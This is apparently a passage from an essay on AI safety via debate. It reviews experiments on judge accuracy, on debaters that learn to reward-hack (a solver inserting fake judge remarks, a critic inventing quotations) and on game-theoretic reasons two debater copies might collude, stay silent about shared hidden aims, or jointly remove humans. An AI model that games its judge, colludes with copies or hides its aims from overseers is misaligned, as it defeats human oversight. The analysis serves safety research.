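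Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that several judges could vote. In this experiment, when confident judges' votes counted for more, the group's verdict was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. More confident judges were also right more often. Those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they gave only about a quarter of the verdicts.

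Voting did not significantly help AI judges. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate, even though nobody had given it a false belief. People and small models were both far behind the debaters on Carro and colleagues' rough measure of ability, yet only the people improved. So the size of the gap alone does not determine whether a judge benefits.

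Human judges have other weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a strong early claim that might influence how the judge saw later evidence. This side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

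Among 369 judges, these devices moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 14.2 points. No single device had a statistically significant effect. Ordinary rhetoric might work less well, because the researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting changed the verdict of at least one AI judge and pushed none the other way. Training could teach both debaters to use such devices, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effects would then cancel out.

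### Debaters that train to win

Debate is a training method, but most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. An early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reports that training debaters against each other raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers did not need to tell the debaters which answers were correct. Training consultants to be more convincing produced no such gain. But the debates were about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and the researchers assigned each debater a side.

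*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, 2026) reports a more demanding test at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-family model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In debate training, another copy of the model first wrote a criticism of the solution. The judge never changed, and neither method used the correct answers as a reward.

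Under ordinary training, the solver learned to add fake remarks from the judge or the critic to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge approved more and more solutions even though fewer were correct. Its checking became more superficial, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Debate largely prevented this. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under ordinary training and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain over ordinary training was small, but more importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate and fell with ordinary training. Stable accuracy matters more than a slightly higher peak because developers who don't know the correct answers would be unable to tell when to stop training.

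The result partly addresses the worry about rewarding models for winning. A model trained to satisfy a judge learned to cheat, and adding an opponent with an incentive to expose it greatly reduced the cheating. Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and it learned during training to ignore the instruction. They call this a mild test because an instruction is much easier to overcome than a learned goal.

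In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because length impressed the judge. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words. They think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. Even with the limit, the critic picked at harmless ambiguities in the questions, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions.

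When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought the judge's accuracy back almost to that of the stronger judge. The solver behaved badly too, writing in capital letters and making accusations against the critic. The judge became more reliable even though neither debater had become honest, which gives some support to the idea that rivals can cancel out each other's persuasion.

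In a separate trial, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic to recognise whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this accurately. They then rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too erratic to learn from. A debater that can tell which solutions are right may therefore still be unable to convince a weak judge, even in a subject where both use the same mathematics.

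Some other attempts at training have gone less well. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that easier problems in that experiment may explain part of the difference, since the untrained model could already solve most of them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) also describes models learning to exploit AI judges that have no correct answer to compare with. The same thing happened without training when Zhou selected the best of several answers.

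### Does the critic need training?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used that kind of selection instead of training, which takes more compute. The group generated 50 answers to each question and 50 criticisms of each answer, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This let the researchers calculate how accurate the chosen answer would be if the proposer and the critic each picked whatever the judge liked best.

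On programming questions, picking answers by the judge's opinion alone yielded answers that were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy. Picking the most damaging criticisms instead of random ones made no measurable difference, but the study covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

Kenton and colleagues found that the critic did have to learn, since debate with a fixed critic was no better than ordinary training. The two results may be compatible. Selection picks the best answer to one question at a time, while training lets a solver discover a trick that works on a fixed critic across thousands of questions. A critic that keeps learning has a chance to counter that trick.

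Differences in debaters' training may also explain the conflicting evidence on longer debates. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further replies rarely changed the verdict. Their debaters had not been trained to debate, so the critic had not learned to bluff and the proposer had fewer false accusations to answer.

### A test beyond human experts

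None of these experiments shows that debaters who surpass the best human experts on a question can be useful to a judge. The people judging debates about mirror life may have lacked a concept that biologists already have. In the maths experiments, the debaters and the judge were closely related models with similar training. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between people and a superhuman AI might cause different kinds of failure.

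A practical reason for this limit is that researchers have to know the right answer to score a verdict, and the easiest questions to score are ones that people have already answered. Researchers could get around this by using problems that a computer can settle but people cannot.

Chess endings would be suitable for an experiment because computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position with up to seven pieces. These include some wins that take hundreds of moves and that grandmasters struggle to explain.

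1. Researchers choose positions that strong players misjudge even after lessons and worked examples. Half are wins for White and half are draws.
2. Two copies of an AI that plays these endings perfectly argue before a strong human player, one claiming a win and the other a draw. They can explain their reasons and play out a limited number of moves.
3. The debaters train on the judges' verdicts, using other positions. A consultant trains in the same way but without an opponent.
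4. The researchers compare how often the judges are right alone, after consultancy and after debate, and repeat the comparison as training continues.

The limit on moves matters most. If the debaters could play on for hundreds of moves, the judge would only have to recognise checkmate, like the referee in Shah's comparison. With a limit of ten, the judge would have to assess an unfinished position using what the debaters had explained. If judges did well only with a high limit, they would need the debate to reach a position they could check for themselves. If they also did well with a low limit, the debaters would have conveyed something that the lessons had not. If the judges' accuracy fell as the debaters trained for longer, that would support Yudkowsky's prediction that a strong enough search finds the faults in human judgement.

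Chess has fixed rules, so success in chess would not show whether debate works for research questions. A harder version of the experiment could use mathematical claims that an AI has proved or disproved in Lean by methods new to mathematicians. The judges would hear the debate without seeing the proof, and their verdicts would be checked against Lean's result.

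## Whether two debaters would remain opponents

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, adding a critic with an incentive to expose the solver greatly reduced the solver's cheating. A more capable critic might keep quiet if it and the solver shared a goal the judge would not approve of. A critic that does try to expose the solver may still miss an error because it makes the same one, or give a true warning that the judge cannot tell from a false one.

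### Why a debater might keep quiet

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah described debate as two simultaneous evaluations. A human and the first AI evaluate the second AI, while the same human and the second AI evaluate the first. Both evaluations depend on the AIs reporting what they find. Shah worried that a smart system might notice that it was playing against itself and decide not to play a zero-sum game.

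A made-up example shows when that decision would make sense. Suppose each debater's plan contains a hidden feature that serves an aim they share, and each has spotted the feature in the other's plan. Each can expose it or stay silent. The first number in each cell is the first debater's payoff, and the second is its opponent's.

| | Opponent stays silent | Opponent exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater stays silent** | g, g | −1, +1 |
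| **Debater exposes** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each debater gains g if the hidden feature gets past the judge. If g is between 0 and 1, each debater does better by exposing the feature, whatever the opponent does. Exposing it earns 1 instead of g if the opponent stays silent, and 0 instead of −1 if the opponent exposes it too. Both debaters therefore expose it and get 0, though both would have been better off if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it helps the judge because the feature is exposed.

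That reasoning treats the opponent's choice as fixed. Two identical copies in the same position might instead each conclude that the other will make the same choice. That leaves only two possible outcomes, g for both or 0 for both, so they would stay silent. Yudkowsky calls the general version of this reasoning logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every system that reasons the way it does.

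If g is greater than 1, the debaters can both stay silent even if they don't reason as one. Once both expect silence, neither gains by breaking it, so silence is stable. Exposing each other is also stable, and which outcome they settle on depends on what each expects the other to do.

### How alike the debaters must be

This can matter even if the two debaters are not perfect copies. Let q be a debater's estimate of the chance that its opponent will make the same choice it does. Silence has an expected payoff of qg − (1 − q), and exposing has one of 1 − q. Silence is therefore better when q is greater than 2/(2 + g), which is 80% if g is 0.5 and about 95% if g is 0.1.

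Copies of one network may not meet that standard, because they reason from different text. One speaks first and the other replies, and they may be defending different answers. A debater would also have to accept this way of reasoning, which many people reject when they first meet it in the prisoner's dilemma.

Repeated debates make silence easier to sustain, even between debaters that reason in the ordinary way. Suppose the same two debaters have a chance δ of meeting again after each debate, and each stays silent until the other exposes it, then exposes the other in every later debate. If silence is worth g to each of them in a single debate, lasting silence is worth g/(1 − δ), while exposing the other now is worth 1. If g is 0.2, silence is worth more once δ is above 0.8, which means an average of more than five debates. This requires the debaters to remember earlier debates or have a record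 of them, and to care about later ones.

All of this depends on g being above zero. The rewards in a debate always add up to zero, so two copies that both decline to argue gain nothing from the reward. They gain only if they have an aim other than winning the debate. Shah's worry therefore depends on the debaters having already acquired a misaligned aim that both can pursue at once.

Training also discourages silence. Reinforcement learning compares a debater's reward with its usual reward, which depends only on the verdict and not on the hidden benefit g. If two copies stay silent in 99 debates and one happens to expose the other in the hundredth, that copy gets a reward of 1 instead of the 0 it got for silence, so training makes exposure more likely. Silence could survive only if the copies almost never broke it during training, which would be a form of exploration hacking, or if they broke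 it in training but stayed silent afterwards.

### Yudkowsky's case for coordination

Yudkowsky mentioned collusion only in passing in the exchange about debate. He asked Shah to suppose that someone had managed to stop the two AIs from using logical decision theory to coordinate, then moved on to a different problem. He later defended the claim at more length in an online discussion with Eric Drexler, who is known for his early work on nanotechnology.

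Yudkowsky imagined twenty systems, all much smarter than people, that could each get a better result by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thought it hubris to expect that people could get them to choose betrayal. In his view, each system would estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, given the range of minds they might have, and would cooperate if the estimate was high enough, without needing an ingenious scheme.

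He thinks people could not join such an agreement because they cannot predict the systems' thinking well enough to know which promises the systems would keep. If they could, they would not need to set several AIs against each other, since they could bargain with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate with them.

Another participant objected that systems with different long-term aims would be enemies, because only one of them could control the future. The reply, which Yudkowsky endorsed, was that enemies can still gain by cooperating. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the universe at 1 and being switched off at 0. If they remove the humans who might switch them off and then toss a coin for the universe, each has an expected value of 0.5. Each prefers that to a fight that lets the humans switch both off. Only systems with exactly opposite aims would have no such bargain.

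Debate gives two AIs opposite rewards in order to give them opposite aims. Yudkowsky granted that one of two AIs with truly opposite aims might have a reason to betray the other, but he thought that building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's aims than anyone has. A zero-sum reward doesn't guarantee that the debaters will be opponents, because developers define the reward but training may produce aims that don't match it.

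### Drexler's conditions

Drexler thinks collusion is avoidable. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates an argument from an earlier technical report, he lists conditions that make collusion difficult even for self-interested systems far more capable than people. He is describing teams of AI systems that answer questions and criticise each other's answers. The table compares his conditions with the simplest form of debate.

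| What makes collusion harder | Simplest form of debate | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | There are two | Add more critics |
| A single defector ruins it | Yes, if the judge understands the warning | None needed |
| The systems have different histories and aims | They are copies with opposite rewards | Train the debaters separately |
| The systems can communicate only through narrow channels | Each reads everything the other says | Let critics work without seeing each other |
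| Each makes one decision and sees little of what others do | They take several turns, in many debates | Start every debate without memory of earlier ones |
| They do not share knowledge of their situation | Both may know that they are debating a copy | Withhold information about the opponent |

The simplest form of debate meets only one of the six conditions, although an important one. Some of the changes would also interfere with how debate works, because the halving method needs several turns and each debater has to read the other's last answer to choose what to dispute. Developers could still add a critic that saw only the final transcript and could not message the debaters.

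Drexler argues that most of these conditions are good engineering anyway. A company that wants reliable answers already has reason to ask several different systems, use critics that did not help write the answer, and give each system only the information its task requires, so safety would take relatively little extra effort.

He was answering the claim that very capable systems will always collude. A single workable arrangement is enough to refute that claim, so he said that examples of arrangements that fail do not count against him. A commenter thought this standard unhelpful because developers need to know how likely each approach is to work in order to choose between them. The commenter thought copies of a system were reasonably likely to collude, and knew of no way to build a system that would treat its copy as a stranger.

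Drexler answered that copies need careful handling but are still useful. Developers could treat anything that several copies agree on as coming from one source. They could deny the copies a shared clock, so they could not coordinate the timing of their actions. They could also save a system's state and run it repeatedly from the same point with small changes, to see whether it gave the same account each time. He added that people who hope to solve alignment usually expect to trust a single system eventually, which seemed to him riskier than anything he had proposed.

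Another researcher found Drexler's argument convincing for large and carefully designed groups, but not for two-player games without such restrictions, such as debate. This researcher agreed with Yudkowsky that the chance of collusion in such a game probably approaches certainty as the players become superintelligent. That assessment seems fair, because Drexler gives good reasons to think that collusion is not inevitable in general, but they apply least to two copies of one network in a long conversation.

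### When exposing a copy means exposing oneself

A participant in the same exchange asked what a superintelligence would lose if it were caught deceiving people. Its developers would probably stop using it. If twenty different systems are hiding something and one tells the truth, the other nineteen lose everything, so each has a strong reason to confess first.

Between copies, this threat encourages silence instead. A debater that proves its opponent is planning sabotage also gives its developers good reason to suspect the network both debaters run on, and the developers would probably retrain or retire both. If that reaction reduces the debater's payoff by c, exposing a silent opponent earns 1 − c instead of 1, and silence becomes stable once the shared benefit g is greater than 1 − c. For example, if c is 0.8, g only needs to be just over 0.2.

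Nobody would retire a model because one copy of it pointed out that another had added up a column wrongly, so neither copy gains from leaving the mistake in place. Collusion is therefore a much greater threat to debates about whether an AI is plotting something than to debates about whether a proof or a program is correct.

### How researchers could test for collusion

Suppose hundreds of AI agents, each meant to work alone on a test, found a way to exchange messages and cheated together. This would be a reason not to rely only on separating agents and using many of them to prevent collusion. It would be weaker evidence that debaters would collude, because a debater earns 1 in the payoff table for exposing its opponent, while these agents would earn nothing for reporting each other.

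A better test would offer agents in a safely closed environment a reward for reporting each other. Researchers could vary the size of the reward and compare copies of one model with a mixture of different models. If the copies didn't report each other at rewards that led different models to do so, that would suggest the copies reason as a single agent or avoid exposing the model they share.

### Errors that both debaters make

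Two debaters can also leave a flawed argument unchallenged without colluding. If they were trained on the same data in the same way, they will often miss the same flaws.

Suppose two debaters each miss a certain type of flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, then when the first debater misses a flaw in its own answer, its opponent will also miss it 10% of the time. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, the opponent will miss it 55% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the opponent will miss it every time. The opponent is equally capable in all three cases, so measuring each debater's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference.

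Copies are unlikely to reach the last case. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two copies may notice different things, and a copy rewarded for finding faults may search harder for them than the copy that wrote the answer. But neither these effects nor cross-examination would help with something the network has learned wrongly. A false belief that the judge shares with the debaters is worse, because then nobody in the debate has a reason to question it.

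The same arithmetic applies when developers use debate as one of several safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance of disaster is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

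Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that the methods easiest to add to current models, such as training on human or AI ratings, share almost all their weaknesses. Debate shares several of these weaknesses. It could fail if AI ability grew beyond what a human judge can follow, if judging a task were no easier than doing it, or if what the debaters learned in training carried over badly to new situations. Dung and Mai also say that collusion is a clear way for debate to fail. Training on human ratings doesn't have this problem because it involves no second AI.

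They credit debate with one unusual strength, the ability to uncover a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims, based on the proofs that honest strategies can win. But if both debaters are copies of such a system, they share its hidden aim and may cooperate to conceal it. Debate therefore has this strength only if the debaters don't collude, so the two ratings are not independent.

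Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, a family of methods for finding and changing patterns in a network's internal activity that are associated with concepts such as honesty. Representation engineering does not rely on one AI reporting another, so collusion between debaters would not defeat it in the same way. They think a system that began pretending early in training might fool representation engineering, and they expect debate to help in that case. Both methods still depend on good behaviour carrying over from training. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it is based on judgements about each method, not measurements.

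### When each debater accuses the other

After setting collusion aside, Yudkowsky asked what people should do if each AI said the other's plan was murderous. The debaters would remain opponents in this case, but the judge would learn nothing from their accusations.

An accusation is weaker evidence of danger the more often debaters would make it about a safe plan. Suppose that 10% of plans are dangerous. If debaters accuse every plan they oppose, an accusation leaves the chance of danger at 10%. If they accuse 90% of dangerous plans and 30% of safe ones, an accusation raises it to 25%. If they can produce a particular piece of evidence against half of all dangerous plans but only 1% of safe ones, a judge who sees that evidence should put the chance of danger at about 85%.

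Debaters are rewarded for winning, so a debater loses nothing by making an accusation without specifics and may win the verdict with it. The judge should therefore give such an accusation almost no weight and ask for a specific claim. In Yudkowsky's example of a plan to order proteins and mix them, the accuser could name the harmful step and say what it would do, and the other debater would have to explain what that step is for. They can then argue about that one step, as they would about half of the ledger. Shah's reply that a good plan should have a justification people could understand amounts to hoping that this process ends in something the judge can check.

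Both accusations might also be true. A judge who has to pick a winner would then approve a murderous plan, so the judge needs the option of rejecting both. This option makes debate safer, but it also gives a dishonest debater a way to avoid losing. If a debater scores -1 for a loss and 0 for a double rejection, it can accuse an honest opponent whenever it expects to lose and hope the judge becomes too frightened to approve anything. People would be safe from both plans but have none to carry out. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view that the world needs a pivotal act soon would consider that a failure, while someone in less of a hurry could accept many rejections to get one plan that survived.

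Developers could test in advance how reliably an accusation indicates danger. They could give the debaters some plans that experts know to be safe and others in which experts have planted a danger, then count how often each kind draws an accusation. The results would be informative about plans like those in the test, but less informative about plans too difficult for the experts to assess. A debater that recognised the test might also behave differently in it.

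Shah also mentioned that the debaters might be able to look into each other's thoughts and make credible statements about them. An accuser could then point to the part of its opponent's reasoning where the harmful purpose appeared. Shah did not say how they would do this. The judge would also need an independent way to check such statements, because otherwise they would be no more credible than any other accusation.

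He also compared an AI to a student who can get away with plagiarism even though the teacher is cleverer, because the student knows where the essay came from. An AI similarly knows things about its own thinking that its supervisors don't. Shah thought that research on debate, on reading networks' internal activity and on deliberately testing systems for bad behaviour could solve this problem. An opponent that is a copy of the AI has an advantage because it can ask itself how it would have cheated, but the same similarity makes collusion and shared errors more likely.

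### Different models and rewards for exposure

Using two separately trained models addresses several of these problems. They would share fewer mistakes, each would find it harder to predict the other's choices, and a model that exposed the other would bring less suspicion on itself. If each model had an independent 20% chance of acquiring a misaligned aim, the chance that both had one would be 4%, compared with 20% for two copies of the same model. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

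Using two separate models brings back the problem of unequal strength, which self-play was meant to avoid. Developers would have to keep both models about equally good at the subject under debate, which is harder than copying one. The models might also still strike a bargain with each other, as in the coin toss example.

A reward for exposing collusion would change the payoffs directly. If a debater that exposed a silent opponent earned a bonus b on top of the usual 1, ordinary reasoning would favour exposure whenever 1 + b was greater than g. A bonus taken from the opponent's reward would not sway copies that reason as one, because both would expose and each would gain and lose the same amount. To change their choice, the bonus would have to come from outside the game, go to both of them and be larger than g.

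If both debaters could collect a bonus for uncovering plots, they would have a reason to collude by inventing harmless plots and uncovering them for each other. Developers would also have to penalise false accusations. If an invented accusation fooled the judge 10% of the time and earned a bonus of 1, the penalty for a failed one would have to exceed about 0.11 to make lying unprofitable. A bonus of 10 would require a penalty ten times as large, which might also deter an honest debater with a true but complicated warning.

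No one can measure g either. A large enough bonus could sway a debater that cared mainly about its reward, but a debater that cared about something else would value the bonus only as far as it helped with that, and perhaps no bonus would be large enough. Rewards for exposure are therefore most promising during training, while the debaters' habits are still forming, and least promising against a system that already has a firm aim and knows how to hide it.

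Drexler would go further and divide the work among AI systems so that none has much to gain from deceiving people. Some systems would compete to propose plans and others to criticise them. People would choose a plan with help from competing AI advisers, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate systems would monitor the results. Debate could be used to criticise the plans. If a debater hid a danger from the judge, systems that took no part in the debate could still notice it.

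Yudkowsky thought it would be much safer, though still likely to fail, to build one AI that thought only about engineering, with an alarm that went off if it started thinking about minds. AIs that spy on each other have to think about other minds and about deception, so they learn things that would help them deceive people. The objection applies to any debater, because a debater must understand its judge and expect lies from its opponent. But it has less force for a language model, which has already learned a great deal about deception before its first debate because it was trained on a large part of what people have written.

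Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems might be built so that they did not cooperate, but asked what anyone would do with them that would prevent stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems he would not call weak could excel at limited tasks in engineering, planning and simulated attack and defence, and help people prepare defences before stronger systems arrived. Their disagreement about collusion is therefore also about the capability window, since both accept that some AI systems could check each other but disagree about whether those systems could do enough to protect against stronger ones.
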